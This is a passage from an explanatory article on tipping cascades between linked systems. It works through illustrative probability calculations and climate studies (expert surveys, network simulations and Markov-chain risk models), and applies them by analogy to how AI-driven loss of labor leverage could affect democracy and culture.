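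The design of the localized link explains this failure. The push was exactly zero until the upstream state passed 0, well into its transition. Until then, the downstream element behaved the same way whether the link was strong or weak, so better statistics on the downstream data could not have helped. An observer would have needed to watch the upstream element and know how the link worked.

Warning signs can also appear when there is no danger. Fang and colleagues describe simulations in which fluctuations passed from the upstream system to the downstream one and produced apparent warning signs, even though the downstream system was far from its threshold. They also report a test by Burthe and colleagues on long-term records of 55 groups of marine and freshwater organisms. Rising variance gave a correct warning in only 9% of cases, gave a false alarm in 53%, and missed a real change in the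 remaining 38%.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions this kind of forecast requires. The pressure must change slowly and with a consistent trend, random disturbances must be small and fairly simple, and there must be enough frequent, good-quality data. Politics would probably meet none of these conditions. A country that votes every four years holds only ten national elections in forty years, and the pressure from AI is changing neither slowly nor steadily.

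Du Plessis and colleagues also point out that the value of a warning depends on what people would do with it. If a precaution costs nothing and helps when tipping occurs, there is no reason to wait for a warning. Cheap safeguards for courts and elections would nearly meet these conditions. Expensive measures, such as halting automation across an industry, are harder to justify without a forecast, and a false alarm could make people less willing to act on the next warning.

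### A hypothetical case: employment and constitutions

Suppose labor's economic leverage would take five years to collapse and a constitutional order would take thirty years to change into a different lasting form. Nobody has measured either time, but with these illustrative figures the ratio ε would be about 6 and the cascade would be decelerating.

These durations rule out only one of the seven sequences, the one in which the constitutional order changes completely while labor's leverage is still collapsing. The collapse might leave the constitutional order intact. Constitutional change might also start during the five-year collapse and continue for decades. In that case, employment figures could settle at a new level in year six, when courts and legislatures had barely begun to change, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the political system had survived. Or the government might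 already be weakening the courts when AI begins to replace workers, so that the economic collapse starts and ends during a longer political one.

The kind of link matters as much as the speeds. If the loss of bargaining power is permanent and large enough, a slow constitution only delays the outcome, though people could use the delay to restore some of their leverage or reduce other pressures on politics. If the push comes mainly from unrest during the layoffs, the constitution could pass its threshold and still recover. By the inverse-square rule, a constitution that could withstand a given excess over the threshold for eight years could withstand a quarter of that excess for sixteen.

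The illustration leaves out influence in the other direction, such as a government weakening unions. Ritchie and colleagues expect a weak reverse link to leave their classification essentially unchanged, but a strong one could produce much more complicated behavior, including oscillations.

The assumed speeds could also be wrong. Constitutions usually change slowly by amendment, but a coup can replace a government within days, and a ruler with emergency powers can suspend a legislature just as fast. If political tipping were that fast, the cascade would be an accelerating one. A new regime could be firmly in place while jobs were still disappearing, and political indicators might give little warning before the job losses began.

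## How the pattern of links changes the odds of a cascade

The economy could influence politics without politics influencing the economy, and culture could depend on both or on neither. Such differences in the pattern of links can change the odds of a cascade many times over, even when every link is equally strong. A small calculation with three domains shows why.

### Three linked domains

Suppose the economy, politics and culture each have a 10% chance of tipping unaided over, say, fifty years. Once a domain has tipped, it has a 4/9 chance of tipping each domain it influences. A domain with one tipped neighbor stays intact only if it does not tip unaided (a probability of 0.9) and its neighbor fails to tip it (5/9). Multiplying these gives 0.5, so one tipped neighbor raises a domain's chance of tipping from 10% to 50%, a probability factor of five. These numbers are illustrative.

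With no links, the chance that all three domains tip is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

In a chain, the economy influences politics and politics influences culture. Nothing influences the economy, so it has to tip unaided, with probability 0.1. Politics then tips with probability 0.5, and if it does, culture also tips with probability 0.5. The chance that all three tip is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The chance is the same if the economy influences both politics and culture directly, because each still has one tipped neighbor.

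Two links that both point to culture have a much smaller effect. For all three subsystems to tip, the economy and politics must each tip unaided. Culture then tips with probability 1 − 0.9 × (5/9)², or 0.72, which makes the overall chance only 0.7%.

In a one-way ring, culture also influences the economy, so a cascade can start anywhere. There are three ways for all the domains to tip:

- All three tip unaided, with probability 0.001.
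- Exactly two tip unaided (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027), and one of them tips the third (4/9). This gives 0.012.
- Exactly one tips unaided (3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243), and tipping then passes along two links (4/9 × 4/9). This gives 0.048.

The total is 0.061, or 6.1%.

If every domain influences both of the others, tipping can spread by more routes. When two domains tip unaided, either can tip the third, with probability 1 − (5/9)², or 0.69. When only one tips unaided, it can tip both of the others directly or tip one that then tips the other, with probability (4/9)² + 2 × 4/9 × 5/9 × 4/9, or 0.417. The total probability that all three tip is 0.001 + 0.027 × 0.69 + 0.243 × 0.417, or 12.1%.

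These links only affect what happens after the first domain tips. The first domain always tips unaided, so the chance that at least one domain tips is always 27.1%.

Adding a return link to close the ring raises the chance of a cascade from 2.5% to 6.1%. Strengthening the chain's two links would give the same increase only if a tipped neighbor raised a domain's chance of tipping to 78% instead of 50%. The chance for a chain cannot exceed 10%, however strong its links, because the economy must tip first. Anyone estimating the risk to society therefore needs to know whether political and cultural change would feed back into the economy, as well as how strongly the economy affects politics.

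The pattern of links also determines how much protecting a single domain helps. Halving the economy's own chance of tipping, from 10% to 5%, halves the chance of a cascade in the chain. When all three domains influence one another, the same change lowers the chance of a cascade only from 12.1% to 10.1%, because one can still start in politics or culture.

A stabilizing link can greatly lower the odds of a cascade. Suppose that tipping in the economy halves the chance that politics tips, perhaps because people who lose their jobs organize to defend elections. The chain's probability falls to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25%, a tenth of what it was. A small risk remains because politics could still tip on its own. Klose and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of three lakes. Once they made a link negative, tipping no longer spread to all the lakes below their intrinsic thresholds.

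### When a shared driver looks like a chain

In the next example, the three domains have no links, but a shared driver acts on all of them. There is a 20% chance of a bad state of the world, such as one where AI makes workers, police informers and writers cheap to replace at the same time. Each domain tips with probability 0.45 in this state and 0.0125 otherwise, so its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125, which is again 10%. The chance that all three tip is 0.2 × 0.45³ + 0.8 × 0.0125³, or about 1.8%.

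| Pattern | All three tip | All three tip, if at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Economy and politics both influence culture | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Chain | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Economy influences both of the others | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| One-way ring | 6.1% | 22.5% |
| All linked both ways | 12.1% | 44.6% |
| Chain with a stabilizing first link | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| Shared driver, no links | 1.8% | 9.3% |

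The shared driver gives nearly the same results as the chain. Among 100 independent societies, we would expect all three domains to tip in two or three societies if the domains formed a chain, and in about two if they shared a driver. We have far fewer than 100 independent historical cases, so joint tipping alone cannot prove a link between domains. A correlation between two domains cannot prove one either, because if the economy has tipped, politics has a 50% chance of tipping in the chain and a 41% chance under the shared driver.

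The difference between the chain and the shared driver appears when a government stops the economy from tipping. Among societies where the economy would otherwise have tipped, this lowers the chance that politics tips from 50% to 10% in the chain. Under the shared driver, the chance stays at 41%, because the economy's tipping was only a sign of the bad state.

The order in which subsystems tip doesn't show whether they are linked, either. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* uses the term *quasi-cascading* for a sequence in which a rising pressure tips unlinked subsystems one after another because their thresholds differ. For example, the economy might tip when AI can do 40% of paid work, politics at 60% and culture at 80%. This would look like a cascade, even though no domain had affected another.

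Brummitt and colleagues faced this problem with the Arab Spring. Rising food prices were a plausible shared driver, but a country's food price index did not predict when its protests began. This is weak evidence against a shared driver, because prices that rose everywhere could have brought every country close to its threshold without determining where protests began first. The researchers also found signs that protests spread between neighbors. Eleven of the twenty countries with protests bordered one where protests had started earlier, which was unlikely to happen by chance (p = 0.02), but neighboring countries often have similar economies and governments, so this pattern could also reflect shared conditions. The evidence for spread through Facebook friendships was weaker.

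An event that changed one domain and had no direct effect on the others would give better evidence of a link. If a strike law or a labor shortage restored workers' leverage in some regions but not in similar ones, researchers could check whether political institutions later fared better in the first group. Unlike a count of joint collapses, this comparison imitates the intervention in the example.

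### Links that work against each other

Two subsystems can have opposite effects on each other. Greenland's meltwater weakens the Atlantic circulation, but a weaker circulation carries less heat north and cools Greenland, which is a stabilizing link. In the cusp model, whether this link makes a cascade less likely depends on what an untipped neighbor does.

In Klose and colleagues' equations, an element also pushes on its neighbor while in its normal state. Since a collapsed circulation cools Greenland, an intact one warms it and brings the ice sheet closer to its threshold. Suppose the links have strengths of 0.2 and −0.2 and the outside pressure rises equally on both elements. The ice sheet tips when the pressure reaches about 0.19, half its intrinsic threshold of 0.385, and its collapse then tips the circulation at the same pressure. Klose and colleagues conclude that a cascade between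 two mutually linked elements is more likely if one of the links is negative.

In the alternative form, a neighbor at −1 exerts no influence. With the same links, the circulation tips first, at a pressure of about 0.35, because the partly melted ice sheet pushes it slightly toward tipping. The collapsed circulation cools Greenland so much that the ice sheet tips only at about 0.85, more than twice its intrinsic threshold. The negative link therefore prevents a cascade instead of causing one. The results differ because the ice sheet's intrinsic threshold in this form already includes the heat from an intact current.

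In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model*, Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020) used this second form in a model of five climate elements and saw the same protective effect. When links were very strong and warming exceeded 4 °C, the circulation collapsed but Greenland kept its ice. They considered this outcome hypothetical because it requires a very strong interaction between the circulation and the ice sheet.

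A political example could work the same way. Suppose the loss of labor's economic leverage makes democracy more likely to collapse, but the new regime restricts automation to prevent unrest. The return link, from democracy to the economy, is then stabilizing. In the form used by Klose and colleagues, an intact democracy would push the economy toward tipping. This would make sense if democracies sped up automation, for instance by protecting investors from arbitrary seizure, and the estimate of the economy's threshold left that effect out. Otherwise the second form is more suitable, and the return link protects the economy only after democracy has collapsed.

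Strong opposing links can prevent a system from settling. In the form of the model used by Klose and colleagues, this happens with no outside pressure and links of 0.4 and −0.4. The intact circulation warms Greenland with a force of about 0.4, just over the ice sheet's threshold of 0.385, so the ice sheet melts. The melted ice sheet then pushes the circulation over its own threshold. The collapsed circulation cools Greenland with a force of about −0.4, enough to make the ice grow back. Once the ice is restored, the circulation recovers and warms Greenland again, so the cycle repeats. Links of about 0.35 are strong enough to cause this cycle, because each element's pushes also move its neighbor's resting state slightly beyond 1 or −1.

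Such oscillations were rare in the five-element model of Wunderling and colleagues, appearing for 0.6% of the combinations of settings. Of these oscillations, 86% were between Greenland and the Atlantic circulation. With strong links and moderate warming, about one run in ten oscillated. The researchers suggest that such cycles could have played a part in past ice ages, but call their existence in the real climate speculative. They also think weaker links are more realistic, since an element's own dynamics probably matter more than its neighbors.

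For economic and political tipping to oscillate, a regime's limits on automation would have to restore people's bargaining power, and people would then have to use that power to regain political control. If the regime could suppress them in the meantime, the cycle would stop halfway, with workers back in their jobs but without political influence.

### Larger networks

Researchers have few exact results for systems with more than two or three elements. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* explains that adding one element, or making a link more complicated, can produce a new kind of tipping. For larger networks, researchers mostly rely on simulations.

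Krönke and colleagues simulated networks of 100 identical elements. Most of the networks had about five links per element. They picked one element at random and raised the pressure on it in small steps until it tipped, keeping the outside pressure on all the others at zero. Then they counted how many other elements had tipped, out of those the first could reach directly or through others. They repeated this on 100 new networks for each combination of settings.

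They compared three ways of arranging the links:

- In a random network, every possible link is equally likely.
- In a small-world network, most links join close neighbors and a few are long shortcuts.
- In a scale-free network, new elements tend to attach to those that already have many links, which creates a few hubs.

Tipping spreads between two isolated elements only if the link has a strength of at least about 0.18. This is on the same scale as the 0.2 in the lake example, but here the downstream element is under no outside pressure. In random networks, cascades began at somewhat lower strengths, which fell further as the networks got smaller. Cascades began at even lower strengths in small-world and scale-free networks. These differences mattered mainly when there were few links. With about 19 or more links per element, the three types of network behaved much alike.

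Near the critical strength, a cascade usually stopped almost at once or tipped nearly every element it could reach. When the average cascade size was 50%, almost no individual run was close to that size. Scale-free networks were a partial exception, because their large cascades left out many elements with few links. If societies behaved like the other networks, preparing for the average outcome would be a mistake, because a small shock and a general collapse would both be more likely than anything in between.

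Krönke and colleagues suspected that small loops and shortcuts made some networks more vulnerable. To test this, they first varied the share of links that ran in both directions, but this had only a weak effect. They then varied *clustering*, the tendency of an element's neighbors to be linked to one another. More clustering made cascades possible at much lower link strengths. When they rewired small-world networks at random, clustering fell and the networks became harder to tip.

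They also tested a network based on the Amazon, where trees release water that later falls as rain on other parts of the forest. Each element was a patch of forest, and each link was a strong flow of moisture between two patches in a simulation of the year 2014. Cascades in this network began at a link strength of about 0.08, less than half the strength a single pair requires. Two groups of patches, in the north and the southwest, seemed to tip separately.

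To find out why, Krönke and colleagues built artificial networks that each copied one property of the Amazon network. Some gave each patch the same number of links, while others kept the division into groups. Both kinds were more vulnerable than random networks, but neither began to tip as early as the Amazon network. Something else about the spatial arrangement must matter, and the researchers suggest that part of it may be the prevailing wind, which makes most links point the same way.

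These simulations show that average link strength is not enough to estimate the risk of a cascade. Two societies could have equally strong links between institutions, but the one whose institutions formed tighter groups could be easier to tip. The simulations do not predict the future of the Amazon, because they give every link the same strength regardless of how much moisture it carries.

### Shortcuts and groups

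In *How motifs condition critical thresholds for tipping cascades in complex networks*, Wunderling, Stumpf and colleagues (2020) looked for the small patterns of links behind the effect of clustering. The most important is the *feed-forward loop*, in which one element influences another both directly and through a third. For example, the economy could affect culture directly, by determining who pays for media, and indirectly, by changing politics.

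In one model, a single link needs a strength of 0.183 to tip its target. A feed-forward loop, in which the source pushes the target both directly and through an intermediary, needs only 0.162, about 11% less. At that strength, the direct push falls short of the threshold by about an eighth. The intermediary does not tip, but it shifts about a seventh of the way toward its tipped state, which adds enough push to tip the target. Other patterns have much less effect. A two-way link between a neighbor and either the source or the target lowers the required strength only to 0.180, as does a longer detour through two intermediaries.

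In the three-domain example, adding a direct link from the economy to culture turns the chain into a feed-forward loop and raises the chance that all three domains tip from 2.5% to 3.6%. Running that link from culture back to the economy instead would close the ring and raise the chance to 6.1%, so the feed-forward loop is not always the most dangerous pattern. Any domain in the example can tip by chance, which favors patterns like the ring, where a cascade can start anywhere. The simulations start each cascade by forcing one chosen element to tip, and this favors patterns that pass the effect forward from that element.

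Many overlapping loops can have a much larger effect. When all 100 elements were linked to one another, a link strength of about 0.016 was enough for a cascade, about 91% less than for a single pair. Each element received a tiny push from the one that had tipped and more from all the others as they shifted. A society with many weak links between its institutions could therefore be more fragile than it would appear from looking at any one link.

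Wunderling and colleagues found 2,378 feed-forward loops in the Amazon network, which they divided into 160 patches with an average of five links each. Random networks of the same size had about 123. The loops were concentrated in the north and southwest, the regions that had tipped as groups in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that replanting forest there would be especially effective.

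Grouping can make a cascade easier to start but can also confine it. When links were stronger than 0.183, cascades occurred less often in the Amazon network than in random networks with the same number of links. Few links joined its tight groups to the rest, and some patches had hardly any links. If a country's courts, press and election authorities depend closely on one another, they might fail together even if each link is fairly weak, while institutions abroad remain intact. Stronger ties between countries could help the surviving institutions support the failing ones, but might also let the collapse spread abroad.

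### Cascades that skip a subsystem

The intermediary in a feed-forward loop can pass on a push without tipping itself. Tipping can "hop" over a subsystem in the same way, as in the chain of lakes where the first and third turned turbid while the second stayed clear. Brummitt and colleagues point out that many standard cascade models cannot produce hops, because each element is either intact or tipped and an intact one passes nothing on. The three-domain example has the same limitation. An economy in which labor has lost half its leverage counts as intact, so the example leaves out some of the routes by which culture could tip.

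Hops should still be less common than ordinary cascades, because a hop requires the last subsystem to be close to its threshold already. In the lake example, the third lake's threshold falls by about 0.43 when the second lake tips, but only by about 0.06 when the second lake merely shifts. If all values of the third lake's pressure were equally likely, the range in which a hop could tip it would be about a seventh as wide as for an ordinary cascade.

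Brummitt and colleagues think this could matter most at the edges of a network. A large, central subsystem may absorb a shock with only a small change, but that change may tip a weaker subsystem that depends on it. They suggest this may have happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when hundreds of small American banks failed but few large ones did. Their evidence does not rule out a shared driver, such as the recession, which would also have harmed the weakest banks most. In politics, a large democracy might become only somewhat less committed to free elections, while a smaller country that relied on its support stopped holding them.

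### Stabilizing effects that need two neighbors

Some stabilizing effects depend on more than one neighbor. Ghosh and Shrimali found that joint links between three elements can help a cascade spread, and they also tested joint links that hold it back. Like the first kind, these have little effect until both neighbors have moved toward tipping. In random networks with these stabilizing links, ordinary links had to be stronger for a cascade to occur.

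The same effect appeared in a network built from the friends of one Facebook user. Ordinary links of strength 0.08 caused a cascade, but adding joint links of −0.05 confined the tipping to the first element. The tipping was simulated on real friendships, so the experiment is not evidence of how people on Facebook influence one another.

Public resistance could work in a similar way. Voters might tolerate either falling wages or a weaker press alone, but organize when they saw both. This stabilizing effect would be easy to overlook, because studies of either change alone would find almost no reaction. It would also be an unreliable safeguard, since it would begin only after two domains had moved toward tipping, when people might already have fewer means of resisting.

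## What climate studies found

The link strengths in the examples so far were made up. Climate researchers wanted realistic values but could not measure them, because nobody has observed how the ocean responds when an ice sheet collapses. They surveyed experts instead, and several models of climate cascades still depend on the answers to one survey.

### What the experts were asked

For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) surveyed 52 scientists between October 2005 and April 2006. Nine declined to give probabilities. The other 43 chose which events to assess from a list that included a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, the melting of Greenland's ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift toward El Niño conditions in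 the Pacific. Between 10 and 16 experts gave probabilities for each of these five events.

The experts estimated the chance of triggering each event under low, medium and high warming up to 2200. An event counted as triggered once the change had started or become inevitable, even if it was not complete. Each expert gave a lowest and a highest probability. In betting terms, an expert with a range of 10% to 40% would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happened, and would sell one for no less than 40 cents. About a third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points.

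The survey then turned to links. Would learning that event A had already been triggered change the expert's estimate for event B, and by how much? The answer is a *probability factor*:

PF = P(B, given that A came first) / P(B)

For Greenland's effect on the Atlantic circulation, the factor ranged from 1 to 10. An expert who gave an Atlantic collapse a 5% chance would therefore put it at 5% to 50% after learning that Greenland's melting had been triggered. For the Atlantic's effect on Greenland, which is stabilizing, the factor was 0.1 to 1. For West Antarctica's effect on the Atlantic it was 0.3 to 3, so it was unclear whether the effect would make an Atlantic collapse more or less likely.

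These ranges combine the answers of all the experts who shared the majority view of a link's direction, so the 10 is the highest answer any of them gave. For 12 of the 20 possible links, most respondents saw some effect, and for 7 of those 12, the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely.

A factor of 10 cannot apply to an event that already has more than a 10% chance, because the result would exceed 100%. Kriegler and colleagues knew that the factor should vary with warming, but asked for a single range to keep the questions manageable.

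The probability factor also depends on how likely an expert thinks the first system is to tip, because it multiplies the overall chance that the second will tip. Suppose an expert thinks Greenland has a 50% chance of tipping first, and that the Atlantic circulation has a 5% chance of collapsing if Greenland keeps its ice and a 25% chance if it doesn't. The expert would then put the overall chance of an Atlantic collapse at 15%. The probability factor would be 25/15, or about 1.7, even though losing Greenland's ice makes a collapse five times as likely. The same problem would arise if political scientists were asked how much the end of labor's economic leverage would endanger democracy. Those who already expected workers to lose their leverage would report a smaller factor than those who didn't, even if both groups agreed about the effect of losing it.

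Experts who volunteered for the survey may have been unusually worried about tipping, and asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues reply that experts could express doubt by giving zero as their lowest probability, and did so in 71% of cases for low warming and 10% for high warming. Using cautious assumptions, they calculated at least a 16% chance that medium warming would trigger one or more of the five events, and at least a 56% chance for high warming. The upper limit was 100% in both cases.

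### Four elements and 3.7 million simulations

Wunderling and colleagues turned the survey's factors into link strengths for their 2021 model, which adds a term to the cusp equation for the influence of each linked element. For each of the model's four tipping elements, they drew a critical temperature at random from a range in the literature: 0.8 to 3.2 °C of warming for Greenland, 0.8 to 5.5 °C for West Antarctica, 3.5 to 6.0 °C for the Atlantic circulation and 3.5 to 4.5 °C for the Amazon. Six links connect the first three elements in both directions, and a seventh runs from the Atlantic to the Amazon.

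The direction of two links was unclear, so the researchers tried each as destabilizing, stabilizing and absent, which gave nine versions of the network. They scaled the strength of all seven links together by a factor d, from 0 to 1. At d = 1, the links affect an element about as much as its own dynamics do. The researchers ran each version with 100 random sets of thresholds and link strengths, at 81 levels of warming and 51 values of d, for about 3.7 million simulations.

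The study compared each settled simulation with one that was 0.1 °C warmer and counted the additional elements that had tipped. Two or more counted as a cascade. In one example, warming from 1.5 to 1.6 °C tipped only Greenland when the interaction strength, d, was 0.08. At 0.16, West Antarctica also tipped, and at 0.24, so did the Atlantic circulation.

The table gives the share of simulations with each outcome for warming up to 2 °C. Each row includes all values of d up to the stated maximum.

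| Maximum d | No tipping | One element | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 26% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 42% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Some tipping occurs in 61% of simulations in every row, and the assumed thresholds almost fully explain this figure. One ice sheet's threshold is drawn evenly between 0.8 and 3.2 °C, so it is below 2 °C half the time. The other's is drawn evenly between 0.8 and 5.5 °C, so it is below 2 °C about a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of them is below 2 °C is therefore about 63%. The other two elements have thresholds of at least 3.5 °C, so they can tip by 2 °C only through the influence of a linked element. The links determine how far tipping spreads, so weak links leave the 61% unchanged but turn most cascades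 into single tipping events.

Links also moved the thresholds. At d = 1, the average critical temperature fell by about 1.2 °C for West Antarctica, 2.75 °C for the Atlantic circulation and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. Most of the fall for West Antarctica and the Atlantic circulation had happened by d = 0.2. Greenland's threshold tended to rise because of the stabilizing link back from the Atlantic circulation, and it became much more uncertain.

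Greenland started up to 65% of the cascades, compared with 23% for West Antarctica and 13% for the Atlantic circulation. The Atlantic took part in about as many cascades as the ice sheets did, but usually passed them on rather than starting them. The Amazon could only join cascades that began elsewhere, because the model gives it no outgoing link. When Wunderling and colleagues added the El Niño cycle and ran 11 million more simulations, Greenland's share fell to 40%, but the ice sheets remained the main initiators and the Atlantic the main transmitter.

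These roles also reflect the assumptions. The ice sheets start most cascades because their thresholds are lowest. The Atlantic passes them on because it has the most links to other subsystems, so the first subsystem to tip is not necessarily the most influential.

### Why a share of runs is not a forecast

The 61% is a share of the combinations that the researchers chose to simulate. Lowering the maximum d from 1.0 to 0.1 cuts the share of cascades from 39% to 5% without any new evidence about the climate. Reading these shares as probabilities assumes that every link strength in the range is equally likely, that a Greenland threshold of 0.8 °C is as plausible as one of 2 °C, and that none of these quantities depends on another. Wunderling and colleagues doubt the last assumption because the Atlantic's effects on Greenland and on West Antarctica are probably related.

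The shares also don't show when a cascade would happen. Each simulation ran for at least 98,000 years at a fixed temperature so that slow elements could finish tipping. In the model, at 4 °C of warming, the Greenland ice sheet takes about 4,900 years to tip and the Amazon rainforest about 50. A run counted as a cascade at 2 °C therefore shows what that warming would eventually cause if it lasted for millennia.

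Wunderling and colleagues call their model a "hypotheses generator" and say it is not intended to make predictions. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024), a later modeling study of the same four elements, defines "tipping risk" as the percentage of runs in which at least one element tips. A reader who misses this definition could easily mistake the percentage for a measured probability.

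Comparisons between runs are more informative than the percentages because the same uncertainties appear in every row of the table. The growth of cascades with stronger links is therefore a real property of the model, and so is the fall in the Atlantic's threshold, provided that most of the links are destabilizing.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of adding forces

In *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026) object to how earlier models used the survey. The experts had estimated how much one event would multiply the probability of another, but the models treated that number as the strength of a force.

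The difference is greatest for unlikely events. A factor of 10 raises a 0.1% chance of an Atlantic collapse to 1%. But in the 2021 model, if d is above about 0.18, a link with the maximum strength of 10 makes the collapse certain once Greenland has melted, even if no warming acts on the ocean directly. This probably helps explain why the thresholds fell so steeply as d rose to 0.2 and then leveled off.

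The new model, published in April 2026, treats each subsystem as a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed or calculable probabilities at each step. There are two states, prosperous and degraded. Each year, a prosperous subsystem has some chance of collapsing and a degraded one has some chance of recovering. The links change the chance of collapse:

p′ = p × (1 + Σ a⁺D) / (1 + Σ a⁻D)

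Here p is the yearly chance of collapse without links, and p′ is the effective chance with them. D is the probability that a neighbor is degraded, a⁺ is the weight of a destabilizing link from that neighbor, and a⁻ is the weight of a stabilizing one. Σ is the sum over all neighbors.

A subsystem's yearly chance of tipping, p, depends on how fast it typically collapses and on the temperature. For the Atlantic circulation at 3 °C of warming, p is about 0.13%. This is the product of a 1 in 51 yearly chance of completing a collapse that typically takes 50 years, and a 6.6% subjective probability that 3 °C is enough to cause one. The subjective probability rises smoothly with temperature and reaches 50% at 4 °C, the best estimate of the threshold. It rises more gradually for subsystems whose thresholds are more uncertain.

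If Greenland has certainly melted and its link has a weight of 10, the numerator is 11 and the yearly chance of an Atlantic collapse rises elevenfold to 1.4%. Ignoring recovery, the chance of a collapse over a century rises from 12% to 76%. This increase is only about sixfold because a probability grows more slowly as it nears 100%.

The formula matches the survey more closely than the 2021 model does, but not exactly. A weight of 10 multiplies the yearly chance of an event by 11, while the experts' factors apply to the chance of triggering the event at any time along a warming path. Two destabilizing neighbors with weights of 10 and 3 multiply the yearly chance by 14, whereas multiplying their factors would give 30. The experts considered one link at a time, so the survey can't be used to decide which is right.

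Using a neighbor's probability instead of its actual state also introduces error. Suppose Greenland has a 50% chance of having melted, and its state will not change this century. The formula then multiplies the Atlantic's yearly chance of collapse by 6, which gives a 54% chance over the century. But the chance is 76% if Greenland has melted and 12% if it hasn't, so the correct chance is the average, 44%. For the same reason, the model estimates how many subsystems will be degraded on average but not how often several will tip together, which was the main result of the 2021 simulations.

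### Nine subsystems, with and without links

Bara and colleagues applied the formula to nine subsystems and 17 links. They included the El Niño cycle because it strongly affects coral reefs and the Amazon, although researchers dispute whether it is a tipping element. The last three columns of the table give the chance that each subsystem will be degraded by 2100, using the median of 500 sets of link weights.

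| Subsystem | Threshold | Typical collapse time | Lowest emissions | Middle scenario | Highest emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 10 years | 74% | 90% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 2,000 years | 1.9% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 10,000 years | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| West African monsoon | 2.8 °C | 50 years | Under 0.1% | 14% | 58% |
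| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 100 years | Under 0.1% | 0.7% | 28% |
| Atlantic circulation | 4.0 °C | 50 years | 0.2% | 2.1% | 37% |
| Northern permafrost | 4.0 °C | 50 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 33% |
| El Niño cycle | 4.5 °C | 100 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 14% |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 °C | 20 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |

The ice sheets are at risk despite their low figures, which give the chance that an ice sheet will already have collapsed by 2100. The 2009 survey instead asked whether its collapse would have become inevitable. If warming stayed between 1.5 and 2 °C for many thousands of years, the two ice sheets and the reefs would each have more than a 90% chance of being degraded.

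Bara and colleagues ran the model with and without links between subsystems to measure the links' effect. By 2100, the difference was mostly small. By 2350, the links had raised the Atlantic circulation's risk of tipping by 10 to 15 percentage points on average in the two scenarios with the highest emissions. They had much less effect in the other scenarios because the subsystems that tipped were either reefs, which don't influence other subsystems, or ice sheets, which changed too slowly to affect them much.

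Links between subsystems mattered most when warming stayed near a subsystem's threshold. At a constant 3 °C, they eventually raised the risk of Atlantic circulation collapse by about 30 percentage points. At 6 °C, they lowered the risk of losing Arctic winter sea ice by about 20 percentage points, because a collapsed circulation cools the Arctic. Greenland's long-term risk of tipping peaked at about 1.7 °C of warming, then fell as the Atlantic circulation became more likely to collapse, and leveled off near 77% between 4 and 5 °C.

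Across all nine subsystems, the Atlantic's protective links offset much of the harm from the other links, and Bara and colleagues describe the net effect on the total as "somewhat weak". The Atlantic's effective threshold fell by only about 0.4 °C, compared with 2.75 °C for the strongest links in the 2021 study. The figures are not strictly comparable because the models define thresholds and link strengths differently. But the studies draw on the same survey, so the large gap suggests that how expert opinion is turned into equations matters at least as much as the opinion itself.

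Greenland's protection at high temperatures may be an artifact. The model lets a melted ice sheet regrow, very slowly, with the same yearly chance at 4 °C as at 1 °C, and it assumes every subsystem takes ten times as long to recover as to collapse. Bara and colleagues made this choice because researchers know little about recovery. They expect it to have little effect over a few centuries, but accept that over millennia it could outweigh the effects of the links between subsystems.

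When the direction of a link was unclear, the researchers sampled its weight evenly from positive and negative values. West Antarctica's effect on the Atlantic ranged from −3 to +3, and the Atlantic's effect on the Amazon from −5 to +5. They left out two other links whose direction and strength were both unclear.

When a link's weight is drawn evenly from positive and negative values, the link still raises risk on average, because the increases are larger than the decreases. A weight of +5 multiplies the Amazon's yearly chance of collapse by 6, while −5 divides it by 6. If the Atlantic circulation has collapsed, averaging over the whole range nearly doubles the Amazon's yearly chance of collapse. This average is correct for someone who has no idea of the sign, but the higher risk is not evidence that an Atlantic collapse would harm the forest.

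### One old survey behind several studies

In *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*, Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence for 19 links and rated the direction and strength of each, along with the level of agreement in the literature. The table compares some of their ratings with the factors from 2009.

| Link | Probability factor in the 2009 survey | Rating in the 2024 review |
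|---|---|---|
| Greenland to Atlantic circulation | 1 to 10 | Destabilizing, strong |
| Atlantic circulation to Greenland | 0.1 to 1 | Stabilizing, strong |
| Greenland to West Antarctica | 1 to 10 | Destabilizing, moderate |
| West Antarctica to Greenland | 1 to 2 | Destabilizing, weak |
| Atlantic circulation to West Antarctica | 1 to 1.5 | Destabilizing, strength unclear |
| West Antarctica to Atlantic circulation | 0.3 to 3 | Direction unclear, weak to moderate |
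| Atlantic circulation to Amazon | 0.5 to 4 | Direction unclear, moderate |
| El Niño cycle to Amazon | 0.8 to 1.5 | Destabilizing, strong |

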